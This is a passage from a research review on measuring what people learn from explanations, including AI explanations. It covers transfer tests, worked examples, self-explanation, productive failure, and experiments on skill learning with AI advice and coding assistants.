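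On the first program, 88.8% of students with varied explanations and 87.8% of students with general ones answered the multiple-choice question correctly. On the other two programs, every group scored above 90%. Scores this high leave little room for even a much better explanation to raise them, which is known as a ceiling effect. The study also had no group without explanations, and many students might have answered correctly without reading one.

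Open-ended questions left more room for the groups to differ. On the first program, one question asked students to compare recursion with a loop, and 47.9% of those with varied explanations answered correctly, compared with 40.2% of the others. The gap was about 8 points on all three programs, but the overall effect was not significant after Bernstein and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The questions also covered the same code as the explanations, so they measured comprehension of the lesson and not transfer to new programs.

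The opposite flaw is a floor effect, where hardly anyone can solve a problem after either of two explanations, so the test can't show which explanation was better. Researchers can test the problems beforehand on people who haven't seen the explanation, and drop any problems that nearly everyone gets right. They also need to check that some people can solve the hard problems after a good lesson.

### Testing again after a delay

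Most of the trials described so far tested people within minutes. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a 2015 review, the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguish learning, which lasts, from performance, which is what people can do during or just after practice. Cramming, for example, often produces better results at the end of a session than spreading practice out, but worse results later. Similarly, an explanation that produces the highest scores on an immediate test might no longer do so a week later.

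*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) measured how quickly transfer to the radiation problem fades. This table combines results from two of its experiments for people who had read and compared two stories with the same kind of solution.

| When they tried the problem | Solved before the hint | Solved before or after the hint |
|---|---|---|
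| Immediately | 47% | 68% |
| After about 30 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire | 11% | 71% |
| After a week | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour, people solved the problem without a hint at roughly the rate expected of those who had read no story. With a hint, however, the people who had waited did as well as those who tried the problem right after reading the story. They still had the knowledge but no longer thought of using it. After a week, fewer people could solve the problem even with a hint, which suggests they had also lost some of the knowledge.

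In a later experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak found that a change of context also sharply reduced unprompted transfer, even when the test was immediate. When two tasks follow each other in one session, people may guess that the experimenter means them to be connected. A delayed test in a different setting removes that clue.

The delay before the test should match what the explanation is meant to do. An explanation meant to help someone through an afternoon's work does not need a test a month later, but one meant to train a technician does. It is best to test different people at each delay, because answering questions helps people remember the material and would raise their later scores. Researchers also have to report how many people in each group did not return, since those who do may be keener learners.

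### Testing how well people learn the next thing

In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz objected to the usual kind of transfer test. They called it "sequestered problem solving", because people work alone without books, colleagues or a chance to try something and revise it. Outside tests, people can usually look things up when they meet a new problem. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier study helps people learn something new.

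One example compares children of about eleven with college students, who were all asked to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group produced a good plan, so on a conventional test the students' extra years of schooling would seem to have made little difference. But when both groups listed questions they would want answered, the children asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the students asked about the ecosystems that eagles depend on. The students were better prepared to learn what they needed.

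To grade an explanation this way, researchers could give people one of two explanations of the cable problem, then teach both groups the same short lesson on cables whose joints fail at different rates and test them on it. If one group did better, its explanation may have prepared people to learn more from the lesson, or it may have taught them enough to solve the test problems directly. To distinguish these possibilities, half of each group should take the test without the lesson. The lesson will raise scores more in the group whose explanation better prepared people to learn.

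This test can detect partial understanding that a conventional one would miss. It also takes more resources, and its result depends on the second lesson. If that lesson is so clear that everyone learns the material from it, the test will not show differences between the first explanations.

### Is far transfer too rare to use as a yardstick?

Psychologists have disagreed about far transfer since Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, to which Charles Judd replied in 1908 that every experience "has in it the possibilities of generalization". Barnett and Ceci pair that exchange with one from the 1990s, in which Diane Halpern wrote that many studies had shown people learning critical thinking in ways that carry over to new contexts, while Douglas Detterman wrote that reviewers were "in almost total agreement that little transfer occurs".

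If Detterman is right, far transfer is a poor way to grade explanations because almost all of them will fail. In the radiation experiments, a researcher who tested people only after half an hour and without a hint would have concluded that they learned nothing from the stories, although most could use them once prompted. Low success rates also mean that trials need many people. Reliably telling a 20% success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 people in each group.

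But transfer depends heavily on the lesson and the test. Holyoak and Koh gave the lightbulb problem to students whose psychology course had covered the radiation problem three to seven days earlier. Without any hint, 81% found the solution, compared with 10% of students whose course had not covered it. Lasers resemble X-rays, so this was not far transfer in every sense, but the students did apply a medical solution to a physics problem after a delay and in a new setting. Catrambone and Holyoak also raised unprompted transfer to the radiation problem after a week. They gave people three stories, asked detailed questions about the features that mattered, and reworded the problem slightly to bring out what it shared with the stories. They also cite studies in statistics and algebra in which teaching an abstract rule together with examples produced substantial unprompted transfer. Many AI explanations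 also try to teach a rule with examples, so their readers may do better than people who read a story about a general and had to find the principle themselves.

Barnett and Ceci think estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, and note that nobody had tested the critical conditions for many of the main questions. It makes sense to grade explanations mainly with problems that change the numbers, the setting or the conditions for the rule, since a good explanation can plausibly help with these. Very distant problems are worth adding if the researchers can recruit enough participants and also pose these problems with a hint. A high score on them is strong evidence that an explanation taught something general, but a low score is weak evidence that it didn't, because people often fail to use what they know.

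## The learning process: what worked examples and explanations do for a novice

People can apply a method to new numbers or a new setting only if they remember it from studying the first problem. Education researchers have studied how people learn methods this way since the 1980s, mainly with worked examples. A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. Many AI explanations take this form. For example, a chatbot that solves an equation usually writes out the steps.

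### From a solved problem to a reusable method

Suppose a student has to solve (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a* but knows no method, so they must search for one. They compare the equation with the goal, notice that *b* and *c* are in the way, and look for a move that removes one of them. Subtracting *b* from both sides seems sensible but leaves *a* inside the fraction, so they go back and try something else. Meanwhile, they have to remember the goal, the current equation and the moves that failed.

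All of this takes up working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. The psychologist John Sweller built cognitive load theory on this limit. *Student Learning* (Lee and Anderson, 2013), a review of research on how much guidance learners need, explains that, according to the theory, searching for a solution leaves little working memory for learning. A student can concentrate so hard on closing the gap between the equation and the goal that they reach the answer without noticing what kind of problem it was.

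A worked example removes the search by showing that multiplying both sides by c gives a + b = cd, and that subtracting b then gives a = cd − b. The student can now think about why the multiplication comes first. The division by c was the last thing done to a, so it has to be undone first. A student who remembers this has the beginnings of a schema, a structure in long-term memory that lets a person recognise a type of problem and recall the moves that solve it. To someone with this schema, solving (p − q)/r = s for p is the same type of problem, and it takes little working memory because they recall the method as a single unit.

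Sweller and colleagues later distinguished three kinds of cognitive load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and rises with the number of elements a learner has to consider together, so memorising that Fe stands for iron involves very little. Extraneous load comes from poor design, as when a reader has to hunt for the part of a diagram that a sentence refers to. Germane load is the effort of forming a schema. On this theory, a good explanation keeps extraneous load low so that the reader has room for germane load.

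These loads are hard to measure separately. Researchers usually ask people to rate their mental effort, and a high rating could mean the material was badly laid out or the person was thinking hard about the right thing. In one experiment that Lee and Anderson describe, college students learned to use a database program either by exploring it or by studying worked examples. The explorers reported more effort and learned less, but both differences were reliable only among students with little experience.

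Some researchers doubt that working memory is the main reason examples help. In *Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, Salden, Koedinger and colleagues (2010) review experiments that compared examples with problems solved under the guidance of a computer tutor. This is a tougher comparison than unaided problem solving, because the tutor prevents much of the fruitless search. They suggest that examples may help simply because they give novices the information they lack more quickly. If they are right, a long explanation does little harm as long as it includes the missing facts, whereas a shortage of working memory would make every unnecessary sentence harmful.

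### Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments

Sweller and Graham Cooper published the first major evidence for worked examples in 1985. In reading notes on their paper, Matuschak traces it to two earlier lines of research. Studies of chess masters had suggested that expertise depends on a large stock of schemas, and studies of puzzles had suggested that people learn slowly from searching for a solution.

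Sweller and Cooper ran five experiments on algebra. The first compared pupils in Year 9 and Year 11 with university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. This would be expected if experience had given them more schemas.

The other four experiments tested whether worked examples help novices acquire those schemas. Some students studied a solved equation and then solved a similar one, while others solved all the equations themselves. Studying examples took much less time than solving the same problems. Afterwards, the students who had studied examples solved similar problems faster and made fewer mistakes.

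These benefits appeared only on problems with the same structure as the ones in the lesson, so the worked examples produced near transfer but little sign of anything further. This may be because a problem with a different structure can require a different schema. To solve a = b + ac for a, for example, a student can't just undo one operation after another, because a appears on both sides. They have to collect the terms that contain a and factor them. Sweller and Cooper concluded that a beginner's knowledge of algebra consists of a limited number of schemas, and that drawing general rules from them may take a lot of practice on a wider range of problems.

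Some later results were broader. In a 1994 experiment by William Carroll, high school students learned to translate phrases such as "five less than a number" into algebra. After the same introduction, one group studied 12 worked examples, each paired with a problem to solve, while the other group solved all 24 as problems. The students who had examples finished sooner, asked for less help, and made fewer errors on immediate and delayed tests, including on transfer problems.

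### How much an explanation adds to a good example

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, estimate the size of these effects. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 effects from 55 studies. Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl (2010) pooled 21 experiments on whether adding an explanation to a worked example helps learners, and Lee and Anderson report their averages. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) gives the full results of an analysis that Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018. It covers 69 effects of asking learners to self-explain, which means giving their own account of why a solution step is right or how a piece of text fits together.

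| What learners received | What the comparison group received | Average benefit in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in mathematics | No worked examples | 0.48 |
| Worked examples with added explanations | Worked examples without them | 0.16 |
| Prompts to self-explain | No extra explanation | 0.67 |
| Prompts to self-explain | A supplied explanation | 0.35 |

A benefit of 0.48 means that the average learner with worked examples does better than about 68% of those without. But the effect varies widely. In an earlier version of the same analysis, which Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) presented on a poster under the same title, the average was 0.43, but individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative. The evidence is strongest for problems with a fixed solution procedure, where Renkl (2023) describes the effect as robust in *Using Worked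 Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*. Much of what people ask an AI to explain, such as a medical diagnosis or a legal judgement, has no such procedure.

For anyone grading explanations, the most important number in the table is 0.16, the effect of adding a supplied explanation when the learner already has a good example. This effect is small. The average learner with the explanation does better than about 56% of those who had only the example. A trial would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size. A trial as small as the board-game one could easily miss the benefit even if the explanation helped as much as the average one written by education researchers.

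Explanations improved learning by an average of 0.36 standard deviations when the goal was conceptual knowledge (knowing why a method works), and by less when the goal was to carry out a procedure. The average improvement was 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics, with no clear benefit in science or instructional design.

In these experiments, the small gain of 0.16 came from adding commentary, such as a paragraph on why the second line follows from the first, to worked examples that already showed every step. An AI that writes out the steps gives its readers a worked example, and they may gain a good deal over Michie's comparison group, which sees only cases and their right answers.

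Two studies help explain why commentary adds so little. In a 2006 study of probability problems by Peter Gerjets and colleagues, students who received more explanation took longer to study and did no better on the test, yet believed they had learned more. In a 1990 experiment on geometric optics by Mark Ward and Sweller, tenth-graders had to look back and forth between a worked example and a separate block of explanatory text. They did no better than students who had only solved problems, and worse than students who had the example without the text.

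### Learners who explain the steps to themselves

Some readers may also gain little from a supplied explanation because they would have worked it out anyway. *Self-explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) examined what eight students did while learning Newtonian mechanics from a college textbook. The students passed tests on the background material, read the chapter and then studied worked examples while thinking aloud. Afterwards they solved problems alone, and the researchers divided them into good and poor learners by their scores.

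The good learners had said much more about the examples. They also worked out when each step applies and what it achieves. For example, if a solution began with the knot where three strings meet, without a stated reason, a good learner might remark that all the forces act at that point. Good learners also noticed more often that they hadn't understood something. When they got stuck on a later problem, they went back to an example with a specific question.

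This study had only eight people and no random assignment, so it can't show that explaining caused the better scores. The good learners spent longer on the examples, and people who understand more may have more to say. In 1997, Renkl held study time constant and again found that the successful learners were those who explained. Some related each step to an underlying principle, while others predicted the next step and turned the page to check. Those who predicted tended to know more at the start.

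Experiments that prompt some learners to self-explain are better evidence of cause. Bisra's average effect of self-explaining was 0.67 against comparison groups that got no extra explanation and 0.35 against groups that got a ready-made explanation of the same points, although the second figure rests on only six studies. Producing an explanation therefore seems to help more than reading the same information, perhaps because learners have to retrieve what they already know and connect it to the new step.

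Self-explaining is slow, and a weakness of this evidence is that 47 of the 69 comparisons didn't report how long each group studied. The average effect was 0.72 where the self-explainers took longer and 0.41 where the times were equal. This difference was not statistically significant, but 0.41 is a safer estimate of the effect of self-explanation in a fixed study period.

The meta-analyses also seem to disagree about whether to add prompts to worked examples. In Bisra's analysis, learners who studied worked examples gained 0.36 from prompts. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had smaller effects in studies that paired them with prompts, but those studies may differ from the others in many other ways, such as the difficulty of the topic. Bisra's figure is the more direct test because it comes from experiments that gave prompts to only some learners, but it covers only eight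 studies. The quality of the prompt probably matters too. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2017), who reviewed self-explanation in mathematics and found small to moderate gains, recommend asking learners to explain why correct answers are correct and why common misconceptions are wrong.

Supplying an explanation can discourage self-explanation. In 2006 Silke Schworm and Renkl taught student teachers how to design good worked examples. Some could read explanations, some had prompts to write their own, some had both and some had neither. The explanations helped people who had no prompts but reduced learning among those who did, because people who could read an explanation wrote fewer of their own. A fluent AI explanation could have the same effect on readers who would otherwise have explained the material to themselves.

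### What changes the result

Prior knowledge has the best-documented influence on how much worked examples help. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues trained apprentices in manufacturing companies to program the controllers that run industrial machinery. Apprentices who studied worked examples did better early in the training than those who only solved problems, but worse by the end. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already has the schema gains nothing from reading the steps, and has to spend time matching them to what they know. According to the information account, experienced learners need practice to become fast and accurate, which studying an example doesn't provide.

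Learners can also know too little to benefit fully from worked examples and explanations. In experiments by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Jon Star, seventh-graders studied two ways to solve equations such as 3(x + 1) = 15, either multiplying out the bracket first or dividing both sides by 3 first. Pupils who saw both solutions side by side became better at choosing an efficient method than pupils who saw them on separate pages. But in a later study, pupils who had not attempted any algebra on the pretest learned less when they compared methods, because they had to follow two unfamiliar solutions at once. A similar limit may explain why, in the circuit-testing trial, experts' explanations helped mainly those who had done well on their first problem.

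Varied examples can show a learner which features of a problem matter, since whatever stays the same across problems about a fortress, a tumour and a lightbulb is likely to be the principle. However, Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer found in 1994 that variety helped only when the format kept extraneous load low, as worked examples do. Learners who had to solve the varied problems themselves did not benefit from the variety.

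Labels are an easier way to bring out structure. Richard Catrambone showed in 1998 that learners benefit when a worked example groups related steps and gives each group a short label. A label such as "find the total" shows learners that the steps share a purpose, or subgoal, and prompts them to work out what it is. When a new problem needs different steps to reach the same subgoal, they know what they are trying to achieve, whereas a learner who memorised the steps as one long list cannot easily tell which ones to change.

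Since examples help early and practice helps later, a lesson can move from one to the other by fading. The learner first sees a complete solution, then solutions with more and more steps left to fill in, and finally a problem with no steps given. Renkl and colleagues found that fading improved near transfer compared with alternating examples and problems. Salden and colleagues later had a geometry tutoring program remove each step only when its estimate of the student's knowledge was high enough. On delayed tests, these students did better than students whose steps were removed on a fixed schedule. A fixed written explanation can't adapt to each reader this way, but a chatbot could.

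Interesting but irrelevant material, which psychologists call seductive details, usually impairs learning. In 1998 Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students a text on how lightning forms. Some versions also included vivid facts, such as stories about people struck by lightning. Readers of those versions remembered less of the explanation and thought of fewer solutions to transfer problems. Even relevant material can be unnecessary. Paul Chandler and Sweller found that people sometimes learned more from a diagram alone than from the same diagram with text.

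### Productive failure

Some researchers think novices should struggle with a problem before anyone explains how to solve it. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) illustrates this with the standard deviation. In direct instruction, a teacher explains the concept and the formula, and students then use them on problems. Productive failure reverses the order. Students might first get the goals that three footballers scored each season and try to invent a way to measure who is most consistent. Few will arrive at the standard deviation, and the teacher then teaches it by building on their attempts.

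Attempting the problem may prepare students for the lesson by bringing to mind what they already know and showing them where it falls short. A student who added up each player's differences from his average and got zero every time has a reason to care why the formula squares them. This resembles Bransford and Schwartz's idea of preparation for future learning, since the attempt may look worthless until the lesson comes.

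Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before instruction outperformed those who had instruction first by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. But Sinha told Tech & Learning that instruction first works just as well for learning to compute a standard deviation. Problem solving first seems to work better when students need to understand the steps or apply them in another context. Students in second to fifth grade did not show the same advantage from solving problems first.

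Advocates of worked examples reply mainly that searching for a solution places a heavy load on an inexperienced learner's working memory, an argument Likourezos and Kalyuga restate. They can also point out that productive failure ends with full instruction, so its success does not support leaving people to discover things alone. In a meta-analysis, Alfieri and colleagues (2011) found that learners did an average of 0.38 standard deviations better with explicit instruction than with unassisted discovery.

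Research on teaching children to design experiments supports this reply. David Klahr and Milena Nigam compared direct instruction with discovery for third- and fourth-graders who were learning to change only one factor at a time. Many more children mastered the idea through direct instruction. When the children later judged science-fair posters, a far-transfer task, those who had mastered the idea did equally well whichever way they had learned it. This suggests that whichever lesson teaches the most people will also produce the most far transfer.

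The effect of teaching order is also difficult to isolate. In productive failure, the teacher often compares the students' faulty solutions with the correct one. If the group that gets instruction first never sees that comparison, its lesson differs in content as well as order. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), by Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, tested whether students need to make the failed attempt themselves. Students who watched another student's whole attempt gained more from the lesson than students who made their own. Prior knowledge also helped the students who watched, but made no difference to those who attempted the problem. Seeing why a plausible method fails may therefore matter more than struggling with the problem.

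Much of the dispute between worked examples and productive failure is about different outcomes. Worked examples reliably help novices carry out a procedure quickly, while the case for productive failure is based on conceptual knowledge and transfer in older students. An AI explanation meant to produce transfer might work better if the reader tries the problem first, or if the explanation shows a tempting wrong answer and explains why it is wrong.

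### Predictions for a written AI explanation

Classroom research suggests several predictions that a transfer test could check. For example, the explanation of how to find a faulty cable joint by repeatedly halving the possible locations could be written in two versions. One shows the steps and gives the reason for them in 150 words, and the other adds background and encouragement and takes 600. If both groups have the same fixed study time, readers of the long version should do no better on new problems, and possibly worse, but should feel that they understood more. Higher transfer scores for the long version would count against the working-memory account and suggest that the short version left out something novices needed.

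Another trial could keep the length the same and vary whether the text states the principle. One version would list the checks to make. The other would drop some detail to add that each check should leave half the suspects, if all are equally likely to have failed. Explanations have helped conceptual knowledge more than procedures, so stating the principle should make little difference when only the number of joints changes. It should help more when the problem is about jars of sauce, or when one joint causes most of the faults. A trial that changed only the number of joints would probably miss the benefit.

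The effect should also depend on the reader. A full step-by-step solution should help people who score poorly on the pretest but do little for experienced technicians, or even slow them down. If the technicians gain more than the novices, the text probably assumes knowledge that novices lack, and a simpler example should come first. Researchers need to plan this comparison before they collect data. They also need to recruit enough people, because detecting a difference between two groups' benefits takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single benefit of the same size.

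## Explanations given alongside AI advice: do people learn the task?

Many people read AI explanations only to make a decision, whereas people who study worked examples usually want to learn. In a typical decision-support setting, a person sees a case, such as a patient's symptoms or a loan application, along with an AI's recommendation and the reason for it. The person then accepts the recommendation or chooses something else. Anything they learn about the task is a by-product, which researchers call incidental learning.

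People often make better decisions when AI advice comes with explanations, but better assisted performance isn't evidence that they have learned the task. They could improve just as much by copying every recommendation without reading the explanations.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people did better on logic puzzles with AI help than later without it. In the final phase, when nobody had help, people who had asked for it earlier solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

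### Advice about meals

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured decisions and learning separately. Participants looked at pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each choice depended on one of eight nutrition facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat.

Each fact came up in three different questions, mixed in with questions about the other facts. People answered the first, a pretest, alone. On the second, they got some form of help or feedback. The third was a post-test, again without help. It tested near transfer, because someone who had learned the fact about avocados could apply it to a new pair of meals.

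Every participant experienced three conditions, with the eight facts divided among them at random. In one condition, people answered the second question alone and saw only "Correct" or "Not quite". In another, they also read the relevant fact after answering. In the third, a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant helped them, in a way that differed between experiments:

- In the first experiment, it showed a recommended meal and the relevant fact before people chose.
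- In the second, people chose a meal, then saw the recommendation and the fact, and could change their answer.
- In the third, it showed only the fact, and people had to work out which meal the fact favoured.

Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as normalised change. If *pre* and *post* are a person's shares of right answers on the pretest and post-test, then

c = (post − pre)/(1 − pre) if the person improved, and c = (post − pre)/pre if they got worse.

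Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. The immediate benefit uses the same formula, with the second question instead of the post-test.

| Help from the AI | People | Immediate benefit with AI | Immediate benefit, right/wrong only | Learning with AI | Learning, right/wrong only | Learning, fact after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact | 251 | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
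| Own choice, then recommendation and fact | 268 | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Fact only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

Compared with right/wrong feedback, all three kinds of AI help improved people's immediate decisions (r = 0.22, 0.31 and 0.31, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large). But people learned more than with right/wrong feedback only when the AI gave the fact without a recommendation (r = 0.23). Gajos and Mamykina repeated this third experiment with new participants, 300 by one count in the paper and 270 by another, and all the significant differences held up.

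When the AI's help included a recommendation, it produced no detectable learning beyond that from right/wrong feedback. This alone is weak evidence, because each person's score in a condition depended on only two or three facts, so a small effect could go unnoticed. More convincing evidence is that the same people learned significantly more from the same facts when they read them as feedback after answering than when they read them with a recommendation (r = 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second).

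### Was it mental effort?

Gajos and Mamykina attribute these results to mental effort. A person who sees a recommended meal can choose it without thinking about avocados, but a person who sees only the fact about avocados has to reason from it to benefit. They cite a similar result from navigation research by Sanorita Dey and colleagues. Two displays showed people their position on a map, and one also showed arrows for each turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned more about the area without the arrows.

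The personality data also fit this account. People who said they enjoy hard thinking learned more from the fact alone than people who enjoy it less (0.388 against 0.255). The two groups did not differ significantly with either kind of ordinary feedback.

But Gajos and Mamykina inferred effort from the learning it was supposed to explain, rather than measuring it directly, so other explanations need to be ruled out. One is that people pay less attention to facts from an AI than to facts from human experts. Another is that they take feedback on their own answers more seriously than optional advice. Either could explain why people did not learn in the second experiment, but neither fits the third, in which the AI gave the facts as advice and people learned from them.

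The screen layout is harder to rule out as a cause. Green arrows pointed to the fact in the experiment that showed it alone, but to the recommended answer in the other two. Gajos and Mamykina reply that people also learned from facts shown as feedback, without such emphasis. The arrows are therefore unlikely to explain everything, but an experiment that varied the arrows and the recommendation separately would settle the question.

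The evidence for the recommendation's effect also comes from comparing separate experiments, since no participant was randomly assigned to see the fact with or without a recommendation. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. This difference is less likely to be the cause because the replication had the same result with only volunteers.

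"Effort" may also be too broad a term. In the second experiment, people had to think about each pair of meals before they saw any advice, yet they didn't learn. They did this thinking without the fact, and when they got the fact, it came with a recommendation based on it. Only the people who saw the fact alone practised what the post-test required, which was using a fact about food to choose between meals. This is close to the self-explanation that helps people learn from worked examples.

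Withholding the recommendation is also easier with two meals than with twenty possible treatments, where a single fact may not point to an answer. The Meal Assistant was always right, so these experiments don't show how well people would learn or make decisions using facts from an AI that makes mistakes.

### Explaining why the likely mistake is wrong

Even if people learn little when an explanation comes with a recommendation, how the explanation is written might still affect how much they learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation and changed what the explanation covered.

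A contrastive explanation answers "Why this rather than that?" Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, researchers call the actual choice the fact and the alternative the foil. A one-sided explanation lists only what favours the AI's choice. If a doctor expected the AI to recommend a different drug, such a list may omit the reasons that drug would be worse.

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. The system that explains the AI's choice for her has four modules.

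**The task model** chooses the AI's answer. It scores each exercise *y* for a person *x* with the formula

f(x, y) = w · g(x, y).

The numbers in the list *g* measure how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and the weights *w* set how much each match counts. The researchers estimated these weights from an exercise expert's rankings. The model chooses pilates for Natalie.

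**The human model** predicts what people would choose instead. It uses the same formula, but with weights estimated from the choices of laypeople who had no AI help. It picks the highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's choice. For Natalie, it predicts resistance training.

**The contrast module** finds where the two exercises differ. For each feature, it multiplies the expert's weight by the match for pilates and subtracts the same product for resistance training. A positive result is a reason to prefer pilates, and a negative one is a reason to prefer resistance training. The module leaves out features with a result of zero.

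**The presentation module** uses the language model GPT-4 to turn these differences into sentences and add everyday knowledge, such as what pilates involves. According to Natalie's explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for her flexibility. The one-sided version leaves out resistance training and also covers the intensity of pilates and her liking for groups.

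The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed results from 628 of them. Everyone chose exercises for five characters on their own, then for 14 characters with whatever help their group received, and then for five more on their own. The AI was correct for 10 of the 14 characters. This table shows accuracy on the last five, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

| Help with the 14 characters | Accuracy alone afterwards | Advantage over no AI, in standard deviations |
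|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Recommendation with one-sided explanation | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Recommendation contrasted with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Own choice first, then a recommendation contrasted with it | 43% | 0.47 |
| Recommendation contrasted with the predicted human choice | 47% | 0.65 |

People whose explanations addressed the predicted human choice later did better without the AI than people given one-sided explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.02). With the AI's help, the two groups had been almost equally accurate, at 56% and 58%, so measuring only assisted performance would have missed this difference. Asking people how competent they felt would not have revealed it either, because their answers were unrelated to how much they learned.

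The group that saw a random contrast scored 6 points lower than the group that saw the predicted contrast, even though its explanations had the same format, including a label presenting the other exercise as many people's choice. This suggests that the format alone doesn't explain the learning, but the difference was only marginal (p = 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a random exercise still made a useful contrast because it was often a reasonable choice for the character. They also used one model of the average person. People's choices varied a lot, so a model of each individual might predict mistakes better.

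Comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help, which could make those groups look better. The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so some of the one-sided group's 7-point lead could come from seeing 14 mostly correct answers. Neither problem affects the comparison between one-sided and contrastive explanations in the same way, because both groups saw recommendations and had the same exclusion rule.

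These results complicate the effort account, because people learned while a recommendation was on the screen. Ratings of mental demand also did not differ between the groups, though a single question is a crude measure of effort. The explanations about meals were contrastive too, since a fact about avocados distinguishes one meal from the other, but people who saw them with a recommendation learned nothing measurable. Repetition may explain the difference, because people saw each nutrition fact only once before the post-test, while the same seven exercises came up in all 14 practice cases. Another possible reason is that explaining why resistance training is second best corrects a mistake the reader was likely to make. This fits the classroom evidence that learners benefit from seeing why a plausible method fails.

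Contrastive explanations also helped some people more than others. After explanations with a predicted contrast, people who scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing views reached 52%, while those who scored low reached 42%. The contrast did not make people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Everyone took the final test in the same session, so the experiment didn't measure whether the skill lasted.

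### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

In these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI would show, but chatbot users can ask for an answer, an explanation or both. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on this situation by the AI company Anthropic.

The participants were 52 software developers who used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

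Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), but with 26 people per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

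The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them to find errors. The researchers had not planned this breakdown by question type, so the result is tentative and needs testing in later experiments.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

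| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
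| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These results do not show that asking for explanations protects learning, because the researchers randomised only access to the assistant, and the developers chose how to use it. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or may have understood more to begin with, and the 86% is an average of two people. Anthropic also cautions that this analysis does not establish that the way people used AI caused their scores. The meal experiments concern a much simpler task, but they are better evidence on this point because participants did not choose whether to see a recommendation.

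Keeping the comparison group from using AI was also difficult. In an early pilot on another recruitment site, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to a site where they could check screen recordings. Without such checks, a trial can underestimate the difference between the groups, or measure assisted performance on what should be an unaided test.

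That quiz came straight after the tasks, but *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports results after a delay, from 55 students. Those who had worked without AI did better on a quiz about the content both immediately and 48 hours later. After 48 hours, 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. This suggests that many students had paid little attention to what they handed in, though it doesn't show whether they could write a new program.

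Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that access to AI improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those without it on a test taken without AI, and 0.21 higher on another test a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

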